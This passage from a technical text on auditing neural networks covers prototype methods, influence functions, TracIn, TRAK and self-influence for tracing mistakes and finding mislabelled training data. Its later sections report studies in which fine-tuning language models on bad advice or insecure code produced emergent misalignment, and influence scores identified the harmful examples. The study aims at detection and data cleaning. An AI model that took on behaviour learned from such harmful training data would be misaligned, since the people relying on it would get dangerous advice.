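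MMD-critic can also run without a network, in which case its output describes the data but not what a network has learned from them. Poché and Hervier suggest running the network on the prototypes and criticisms to look for weaknesses. If the network recognises the flying eagles but not the perched ones, the auditor has reason to suspect a shortcut.

### Evidence that criticisms help

Kim and colleagues tested their method on four people. For each question, participants saw a photograph and six groups within a species, such as red fox and kit fox, and had to say which group the photograph belonged to.

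| What illustrated the groups | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images, same number | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

A good selection is much better than a random one, but it is uncertain whether adding criticisms helps, because there were four participants and the standard deviations were 20 and 41 percentage points. Participants were also slower with criticisms than with prototypes alone. The task was to learn categories, which is easier to score than finding faults but only loosely related to it.

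NIPS (2016) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer remarked that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. Another objected that the paper did not compare its criticisms with any existing method for selecting outliers.

*MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017) later compared its own way of choosing criticisms with MMD-critic's. It linked each handwritten digit to its nearest neighbours and picked the digits where an MMD-based score changed most sharply between neighbours. A classifier trained only on these digits made more errors than one trained on MMD-critic's criticisms, which suggests that the digits *MARGIN* picked were less typical. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may also have made more errors because its training set covered too few kinds of digit.

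### Prototypes of how a network reaches its predictions

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) is a method for finding typical and atypical predictions rather than images. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) apply it to networks that are already trained. PCX treats every unit of a chosen layer as a concept. In a convolutional layer, each feature map is a unit. People interpret a unit by looking at the image regions where it mattered most.

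PCX first gives each concept a relevance score, its contribution to the score of the predicted class. A simple way to calculate the relevance of feature map $A^i$ for class $c$ is to multiply each cell by its gradient and add up the results:

$$\nu_i=\sum_{u,v}A^i_{uv}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^i_{uv}}$$

In the invented Grad-CAM example, if the gradient were the same in every cell of a map, the narrowed joint would have a relevance of 2 and the healthy bone −3. PCX divides these by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 0.4 and −0.6. These scores keep the evidence against arthritis, which the heatmap leaves out. Dreyer and colleagues mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions.

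The relevance scores for one prediction form a vector $\nu$. For each class, PCX collects these vectors over the training images and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p^c(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the weight of a cluster, $\mu_i$ its mean and $\Sigma_i$ its covariance matrix, which describes how the concepts vary together. Each mean is a prototype, and PCX illustrates it with the closest training images. The log-likelihood $\log p^c(\nu)$ measures how typical a new prediction is for its class, and the difference vector $\nu-\mu_i$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than in the closest prototype.

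Suppose "severe arthritis" has one cluster, with a mean relevance of 0.60 for the narrowed joint and 0.10 for the tag. The two relevances vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new image has relevances of 0.35 for the joint and 0.40 for the tag. Its log-likelihood is −4.86, compared with 2.77 for an image at the mean, so the prediction is unusual. The difference vector (−0.25, 0.30) shows that this is because the network relied less on the joint and more on the tag than it usually does.

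Dreyer and colleagues examined a photograph that the network had correctly classified as a flamingo, with a slightly lower likelihood than usual. The network had overused a water concept and underused a red one. The closest prototype showed flamingos standing in water.

If the network relies on the tag in most of the severe cases, the tag will be part of the prototype, and a tagged image will look typical. An auditor therefore has to examine the prototypes as well as the outliers.

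### Faults that PCX found in ImageNet

Several prototypes showed the wrong kind of object. The class "tiger cat", a domestic cat, had prototypes showing tigers. "Passenger car", meant for railway carriages, had prototypes showing buses and cars, and "lacewing" had prototypes showing Leopard Lacewing butterflies, which are a different insect. ImageNet's images came from keyword searches, so an ambiguous class name could bring in a cluster of wrong images.

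Other prototypes revealed likely shortcuts. Two of the eight prototypes for "tennis ball" relied on dog concepts and another on concepts related to people. One prototype for "white wolf" relied on fences. The most characteristic concept for "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image.

PCX also found blur concepts in the classes "milk can", "Windsor tie" and "red-breasted merganser", which contain many low-resolution images. In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, one prototype showed soldiers whose heads were outside the frame. Random cropping during training had removed the helmet but kept the label, and the network had learned to use the uniform instead.

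For the eagle class, a single prototype covered both flying and perched birds, but using four prototypes separated flying birds, perched birds and close-ups. PCX also counts how many training images lie closest to each prototype, so an auditor can see what share of a class's images show the sky.

People recognised these cases while looking through prototypes. The cases show that PCX can expose such faults, but not how often it misses them.

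### How well PCX detects outliers

To test outlier detection, Dreyer and colleagues fitted prototypes to eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as eight breeds of terrier. They then added images from five other classes of the same family and measured how well the log-likelihood separated them from the original classes. With LRP relevances, the AUC was 0.71 for VGG-16, 0.79 for ResNet-18 and 0.83 for EfficientNet-B0. With average activations, it was 0.56, 0.61 and 0.60, not far above chance.

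An easier task is detecting out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. The team trained networks on CUB-200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species) and CIFAR-10, and used existing networks for ImageNet. They then mixed in unrelated images, such as rooms and textures. The table compares PCX with three other methods: the highest class probability; Energy, which combines all the class scores; and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the class average relative to the usual variation. Each value is the average AUC over the three networks and four datasets of unrelated images.

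| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.959 |
| Energy | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 0.647 | 0.843 |
| PCX | 0.980 | 0.872 | 0.991 |

PCX was the best method on CUB-200, the bird dataset, and slightly behind Energy on the other two. Energy did badly on CUB-200 mainly because of one network, EfficientNet, for which its AUC was 0.477 on scene images from LSUN. An auditor who only wants to reject foreign images may therefore do as well with Energy, which needs no prototypes. The lower figures from the animal families better indicate how well PCX handles foreign examples that closely resemble the real ones.

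PCX is useful in practice because a person can investigate its mistakes. For example, PCX mistook one blurred LSUN picture for an ordinary "Windsor tie". The relevance scores showed that the picture and the prototype shared the blur concept, which pointed to a flaw in the network itself.

### Networks that classify by prototypes

PCX explains a finished network, whereas a prototypical part network (ProtoPNet) uses prototypes to make its predictions. Its convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch. The network compares every vector $z$ with a set of learned prototype vectors $p$ for each class:

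$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert+\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.0001$, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69 and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these similarities. Near the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest patch from a training image of the same class. It can then explain a prediction by showing two patches side by side, such as the head of the bird in the photograph and the head of a bird from the training set.

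Auditing an existing classifier this way requires training a second network. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, train a "student" network to imitate the original, using whole training images as prototypes. They add up an image's similarities to its closest prototypes, and a low total marks an outlier. But the student may reach the same predictions as the original for different reasons, so its prototypes are weaker evidence about the original network.

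In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection. Using ProtoPNets trained on CUB-200, they showed that two patches can be close in activation space without looking alike to a person, and that patches that look alike can be far apart.

In one experiment, researchers changed the pixel values in a photograph of a bird by at most 8 out of 255, too little for a person to notice. Before the change, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterwards, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity, and still classified the image correctly.

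In the other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when data come from different sources. For those species, the network found close matches in compressed test images, but the similarities dropped sharply and accuracy fell when it received the uncompressed originals. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, while its explanations showed only birds' heads and wings. In the radiograph example, reliance on a scanner setting could go unnoticed in the same way.

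Hoffmann and colleagues found that varying the training images, or training on deliberately disturbed ones, made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers another remedy, which is to score the visual characteristics that made the network treat two patches as similar. Several prototypes of the white pelican looked the same to a person, but the scores showed that the network relied on different characteristics in them. The scores help most when they cover the characteristics the network actually used, and they may not cover traces of image compression.

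Another difficulty is that prototype networks depend on a kind of heatmap to show which part of an image a prototype corresponds to. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes how ProtoPNet produces the displayed patch by turning the grid of similarities into a saliency map.

### Choosing the number of prototypes and the representation

If there are too few prototypes, one average can represent quite different images, as with the flying and perched eagles, but adding more can create a prototype for a fault, which then no longer looks unusual. When PCX used a single prototype for "carton", photographs of cats sitting in cartons formed a cluster of outliers, but with more prototypes, the cats had their own. Similarly, the closest prototype to one sleeping tiger cat was a tiger, so images of real tigers in the "tiger cat" class would look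 typical.

Using more prototypes improved outlier detection in PCX, but the prototypes varied more between subsets of the data. Each cluster also needs enough images to estimate its covariance matrix. For a layer with 512 concepts, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while a typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become unstable with little data. It is safer to try several numbers of prototypes and check which clusters persist than to rely on a single number.

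The auditor also chooses how to represent the examples, such as by raw pixels or a network's activations. Raw pixels worked for MMD-critic on digits, which are centred and of similar size. In ordinary photographs, pixel distance depends heavily on position and brightness, so two pictures of the same dog can be far apart. Kim and colleagues therefore used activations for the dog breeds. But if training has removed a detail from the activations, such as the trace of a scanner, examples that differ only in that detail will have similar activations. Jitkrittum asked how much the dog results depended on the network that supplied the activations.

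Relevances are narrower still and reflect only what affected the score of a particular class. This helped PCX separate related animals, but the result depends on the method used to calculate relevance. For EfficientNet, the AUC for outliers within an animal family was 0.83 with LRP and 0.73 with activations multiplied by gradients. Relevances can also hide faults in the data. If the network uses only the hospital tag, a tagged elbow can have the same relevances as a tagged knee, and the auditor would need activations or raw images to notice the elbow.

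## Tracing a prediction to the training examples behind it

Prototypes show what is typical, but they don't explain a particular mistake. If the network grades a healthy knee as severely arthritic, the engineer may want to know which training radiographs pushed it towards that grade. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, in which she removes one radiograph, trains the network again, and records how its loss on the healthy knee changes. The loss is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction, and training minimises its average over the training examples. If the loss falls, the removed radiograph contributed to the mistake.

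With 10,000 training radiographs and one hour per training run, this would take more than a year. Influence methods estimate the same changes from the network she already has, or from copies saved during training.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to neural networks. Instead of removing a training example $z$, the technique changes its weight slightly. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on $z$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. If $z$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise the average loss plus $\epsilon$ times the loss on $z$. The gradient of this total is zero at its minimum, so

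$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Let $\Delta$ be the small distance the parameters have moved. The first term was zero at $\hat\theta$, so after the move it is about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. The other term is about $\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

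$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the resulting move by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the estimated rise in that loss after the removal:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means $z$ helped with the test example, and a negative value means it hurt. Sign conventions vary, so an auditor has to check which one a program uses. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its own prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the examples with positive scores support the mistake.

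The factor $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ describes how strongly the training example affects the parameters, and in which direction. It is large when the network fits the example badly, so outliers and mislabeled examples can have a lot of influence. The gradient of the test loss describes which parameter changes matter for the test example. If the training example mainly changes the parameters in directions that barely affect the test loss, its influence is close to zero, even if its own gradient is large.

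The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. If changing the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many examples, the curvature in that direction is high and its inverse is small, so a single example has little influence there. It can move the parameters much further in a direction that few examples constrain. For instance, if only three radiographs carry a certain tag, those three largely determine how the network treats it. Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian when testing a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training 7 then appeared to help the model classify a test 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

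### The mean of four numbers

The smallest possible model has one parameter $\theta$ and predicts the same number for everything. With the loss $(x-\theta)^2/2$, training sets $\theta$ to the mean of the data. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 the mean is 4. The gradient for the number 10 is $\theta-x=-6$, and the second derivative of the loss is always 1, so $H=1$. The formula predicts that removing 10 changes the mean by

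$$\frac{1}{4}\times1\times(-6)=-1.5$$

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true drop is 2. The formula understates the outlier's effect by a quarter because it uses the resistance of all four numbers, although only three remain after the removal. It understates the effects of the other removals by the same proportion. For example, removing 1 raises the mean by 1, but the formula predicts 0.75. The absolute error is largest for the outlier because its effect is largest.

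With 1,000 numbers the shortfall would be only 0.1%. But a network can have more parameters than training examples, and then a single example may be almost the only constraint in some direction. Removing that example changes the curvature in that direction considerably, even in a large dataset.

### The cost of the Hessian

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to compute in full. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ through repeated multiplications by the Hessian, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per test example, and scoring each training example then takes only its own gradient and a dot product. Training rarely ends at an exact minimum, which can leave directions of negative curvature. Damping, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal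 of the Hessian, keeps the calculation stable.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that LiSSA, a common version of this procedure, often takes thousands of multiplications. It also describes EK-FAC, an alternative that needs less computation and approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices. Most of the recent experiments on language models use EK-FAC.

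### TracIn and random projections

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the training process. A training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which lowers the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ by about $\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)$. TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used $z$.

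Suppose the model of the mean is at $\theta=4$ and takes a step of size 0.1 on the number 10, and the test example is 2. The gradients are −6 and 2, so their product times the step size is −1.2, which predicts that the test loss will rise by 1.2. The step moves $\theta$ to 4.6, and the loss actually rises by 1.38, from 2 to 3.38. Garima and colleagues call a training example with a positive total a proponent of the prediction and one with a negative total an opponent. In a small network for handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978.

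Recomputing every step would mean repeating the whole training run, so the practical version uses $k$ checkpoints, copies of the parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ saved along the way:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)$$

Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, because gradients are tiny once training has converged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic for practical training.

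Another weakness is that examples with very large gradients can appear at the top of the list for almost any query. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that this exaggerates the influence of outliers. Dividing each product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine similarity, removes the advantage of large gradients. Garima and colleagues instead left misclassified training examples out of some of their lists. This makes the pattern among the remaining examples clearer, but an auditor looking for wrong labels would want to see the misclassified ones.

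Gradients also take a lot of memory. In the ImageNet network that Garima and colleagues examined, the last layer has about two million parameters. Storing its gradients for 1.28 million training images would take about 10 terabytes per checkpoint, at four bytes per number. Random projection shortens every gradient by multiplying it by the same random matrix, which preserves the dot products on average. With 1,472 numbers per image, as in their experiment, the gradients take about 7.5 gigabytes.

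TRAK also uses random projection to shorten gradients. It treats the network as a linear model near its trained parameters, with the shortened gradients as input features. That model's curvature matrix is small enough to invert. Zhu and Cangelosi report that TRAK needs only a few checkpoints and works for image, language and multimodal models.

The methods an auditor can use depend largely on what the developer has kept. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that an outside auditor often has only the final model, such as one downloaded from a public platform.

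| Method | Needed besides the training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | The training procedure | At least one training run per example |
| Influence functions | The final model | Approximating the inverse Hessian |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and step sizes | One gradient per example and checkpoint |
| TRAK | A small number of checkpoints | Gradients, and memory for their projections |

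All four methods trace a prediction to training data, so a separate audit set cannot replace that data. TracIn can score an image that was never used in training, but Garima and colleagues interpret such a score as the effect the image would have had if it had been used.

### Using influential examples to expose a bias

To check for a suspected bias, the auditor queries the network with an image that has the suspected feature and counts how many of the most influential training examples share it. Suppose the network grades a healthy knee with a hospital tag as severe, and 48 of the 50 training images that most support this grade also have a tag. The fair comparison is with the share of severe cases that are tagged, because images that support the grade "severe" mostly carry that label themselves. If 30% of all training images but 70% of severe cases have a tag, the baseline is 35 out of 50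 rather than 15. The auditor can also crop the tag out of the query image and recompute the scores. If the count drops towards 35, the tag in the query caused the excess.

Koh and Liang showed that such a query can find a bias that the model's parameters don't reveal. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. They removed 20 who were not, leaving three readmitted children and one who wasn't, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients gave little hint of the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when they queried the model with a misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.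 The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

This was a favourable case because the model was simple and the bias came from four patients. If a network learns a shortcut from thousands of tagged radiographs, each has little influence individually, and the highest-ranked examples may be unusual images instead.

Opponents can be as revealing as proponents. Garima and colleagues queried a text classifier with an article about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, which it had correctly labelled "office holder". The three strongest opponents were articles labelled "artist", about a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was a politician. Some articles in the data therefore linked politics with "artist" rather than "office holder".

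Influential training examples don't have to resemble the query. For a network that classified images as dogs or fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. An auditor who expects similar images may dismiss the dog pictures as noise, but images of the other class can also help the network learn the boundary between the two.

### Errors with a common cause

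Reading one list per mistake is tedious when there are hundreds of mistakes, so the auditor can instead write the influence scores for each mistake as a row, with one entry per training example, and cluster the rows. Suppose three training images have scores of −0.9, −0.8 and 0 for one wrongly graded knee, and −0.7, −0.9 and 0.1 for another. The same two images were the most harmful in both cases, so the mistakes belong together. A third knee with scores of 0, 0.1 and −0.8 has a different cause. If the harmful images behind the first cluster all have tags and those behind the other have inverted colours, the auditor has found two faults without naming either in advance. Fulton Wang, Julius Adebayo and others proposed this kind of clustering in 2023. In practice the rows are too long to cluster directly, so the auditor has to compress them first.

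Adding up the scores of the training images in a cluster doesn't reliably predict what would happen without them, because the effects of single examples aren't additive. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, with a mean of 5.2. Removing either 10 lowers the mean by 1.2, which suggests a drop of 2.4 for both. Removing both lowers it by 3.2, because each copy partly makes up for the loss of the other. Summing their influence estimates gives only 1.92. Garima and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of leave-one-out reasoning. If a dataset contains many near-copies, deleting one may change almost nothing, even though together they have a large effect.

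Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the interactions within a group $S$. With $u_S$ as the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ over the group, $f$ as the test loss and $H_f$ as its Hessian, the estimated rise in the test loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S$$

The added term grows when the members push the model in similar directions. In experiments with six combinations of dataset and model, the largest model being a small image network, the new estimate tracked the results of actual retraining much better than the plain sum did. However, it does not correct the estimated change in the parameters. In the example with two tens, if the test value is 10, the plain sum predicts that the test loss will rise by 9.2 and the new formula predicts 11.1, but the true rise is 20.5.

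Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group's total may be near zero because its members have weak effects or because their strong effects cancel. When they split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters each, the clusters often affected the ten digit classes differently, in some cases with opposite signs. An auditor who sees a harmless total for all images from one hospital should therefore look at the individual scores too.

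### What the estimates measure

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters, which is not true of deep networks. Koh and Liang tested their formula on a network that had not converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. Zhu and Cangelosi describe later studies in which estimates for neural networks differed from the results of leave-one-out retraining. The causes they name include the irregular shape of the loss, random starting values and the course of the optimisation.

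*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) disputes that this is a failure of influence functions. It describes leave-one-out, which measures an example's effect by retraining without it, as "not broken, just noisy." Two training runs on identical data produce different networks because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the outcome far less than this randomness does. For example, if a removal changes the average loss by 0.001 and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

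Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore study how removing a training example changes the whole distribution of trained networks. In one of their regression tasks, removing a certain example barely shifted the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also proved that, if training runs long enough, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through the entire run. The proof does not assume that the loss has a single minimum, but it requires training to settle at a local minimum, along with other technical conditions.

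A different response is that influence functions answer another question. According to Choi and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the usual damped estimates approximate the proximal Bregman response function. To compute this function for the removal of $z$, one starts from the trained parameters $\theta_0$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta_0)-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

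Here $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on training example $i$ has moved from the original output. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the objective favors a higher loss on $z$, while the other terms keep the outputs and parameters close to what they were. The estimate thus describes how the existing network would change if it were adjusted to fit $z$ less well and otherwise stay much the same, rather than the network that would have resulted from training without $z$.

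Wei and colleagues propose a similar interpretation for auditors who have only the final model. As a reference, they train that model further with and without the example and average the results over several random orders. Against this reference, simple gradient products were sometimes very accurate at first but became less accurate as the further training continued. Influence functions were more stable, but never as accurate as the gradient products at their best.

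*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the formula itself by removing each example's own contribution from the Hessian before inverting it. In models such as linear and logistic regression, this means dividing the estimate by $1-h$, where $h$ measures the example's share of the resistance. Each of the four numbers in the first example supplies a quarter, so the correction turns 1.5 into 1.5/0.75 = 2, the true drop. On image, text and audio data, the rescaled estimates came close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. All of these tests trained only a logistic regression on fixed features, so they give little evidence about networks whose inner layers also change.

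Choi and colleagues improved group estimates by giving each cluster within a group its own weight. For a model that tells dogs from fish, the share of variation explained ($R^2$) was 0.945 with this method, compared with 0.891 when they rescaled the group as a whole. They measured this against the proximal Bregman response function, so the result does not show that the estimates predict retraining better.

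An influence score gives the engineer a reason to look at a radiograph, but it is weak evidence of how the network would behave if trained without that image. To find out whether the tagged images caused the mistakes, she can remove them as a group, train several new networks, and compare these with networks trained after removing the same number of random images. Removing a whole group usually has a large enough effect to stand out from the random variation between training runs, and the test needs dozens of runs instead of thousands.

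### Concept Influence

All the methods so far start from particular test examples, and the training examples they find may match a test example in irrelevant ways. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a language model that had given violent advice about revenge. The model's answer also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, and ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

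Concept Influence replaces the loss on the test example with the strength of a concept. Kowal and colleagues represent the concept by a direction $v$ in the activation space of one layer, known as a concept activation vector. The strength of the concept in an input $x$ is the dot product of $v$ with the activation $a(x)$, and the influence of a training example on it is

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

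A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the concept. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign, so their scores have the opposite sign. In the revenge example, the method identified training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test Concept Influence, the team fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad, such as dangerous advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The team ranked the training examples by their influence on traits such as "evil", removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned the models again. Another language model rated how strongly the new models showed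 the trait. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset.

Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues also derived faster approximations. The simplest, called Vector Filter, scores a training example by $v\cdot a(z)$, the strength of the concept in the example. Projection Difference subtracts the strength of the concept in the answer the model would have given anyway. The times are for 1,000 training examples and exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which the two slower methods also need.

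| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

Vector Filter did well on a collection of real conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the bad examples contained faulty reasoning but nothing openly evil.

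That failure occurs because the formula contains neither the loss nor its gradient. Vector Filter finds examples in which the concept is present, so with a direction for hospital tags it would list the tagged radiographs, including any that had no effect on the network. The full method would look for images that strengthened the network's representation of tags, some of which might have no tag. Kowal and colleagues tested the full method only on language models, so its use on radiographs remains a proposal.

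### Influential examples without an explanation

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the training examples and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs for each way of choosing which examples to remove. Removing random examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

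The scores were therefore informative, but the team could not say what made an example influential. They had a language model rate the examples for properties such as wrongness, subtlety, overconfidence and potential harm. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was moderate, and choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. A separate classifier for harmful text did not explain the scores either, since removing the fifth of the examples it scored as most harmful barely changed the rate.

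The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. An auditor who computes influence on a smaller or more convenient model may therefore get a misleading ranking.

In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to show how a training example affected a prediction by dividing the example's influence among concepts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations with a few active units out of many, each ideally standing for one concept. Their method assigns part of a training example's influence to each unit, then links the unit to words and image regions in that example. They applied it to models that process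 images and text together, on tasks that included reading chest radiographs. In a test on questions about photographs, switching off the 256 units with the most influence changed 38.3% of one model's answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active units. A person still has to work out what each unit stands for.

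## Finding mislabelled and anomalous training examples

Tracing a mistake to its training examples only helps once someone has noticed the mistake. To check all the training data, the engineer can score every radiograph for how suspicious it is and inspect the highest-scoring ones first. She then corrects the label if a healthy knee is labelled as severe, removes the image if it shows an elbow, and keeps it if it shows a rare but genuine form of arthritis.

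Suppose 100 of 1,000 radiographs have wrong labels. The engineer inspects the 150 with the highest scores and finds 75 of the errors. Precision, the share of inspected images that are faulty, is 75/150 = 50%. Recall, the share of all faults that she has found, is 75/100 = 75%. A random selection of 150 images would contain only about 15 errors. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

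$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times0.5\times0.75}{0.5+0.75}=0.6$$

Precision, recall and F1 would be equal if she inspected exactly 100 images, the number of errors in the dataset. Researchers often use this cut-off because they planted the errors and know how many there are. An auditor doesn't know the number, but she can estimate how many errors remain by checking a random sample of the images she hasn't inspected. If 3 out of 100 have wrong labels, about 25 errors remain among the 850 uninspected images, and she can decide whether finding them is worth the effort.

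### Self-influence

The most common score is self-influence, the influence of a training example on the network's loss on that same example. It comes from the influence formula with the training example in both places:

$$I(z,z)=\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with their mean as the model, the gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6. Without the common factor of 1/4, the self-influences are 9, 4, 1 and 36, so 10 is by far the most suspicious number. The formula again understates the effect of every removal by the same proportion, so the ranking is still correct.

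Self-influence measures how much the loss on a training image would change if that image were removed from the training data. Removing a correctly labelled healthy knee would barely change the loss, because the network would still learn the right label from the many similar healthy knees. If a healthy knee is labelled as severe, the images most like it are all labelled healthy, and the network fits the wrong label only because that one image is in the training data. Removing it would therefore raise the loss on that label sharply. Self-influence needs no validation data, and Zhu and Cangelosi recommend it for deciding which labels people should check first.

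### When the network has memorised the errors

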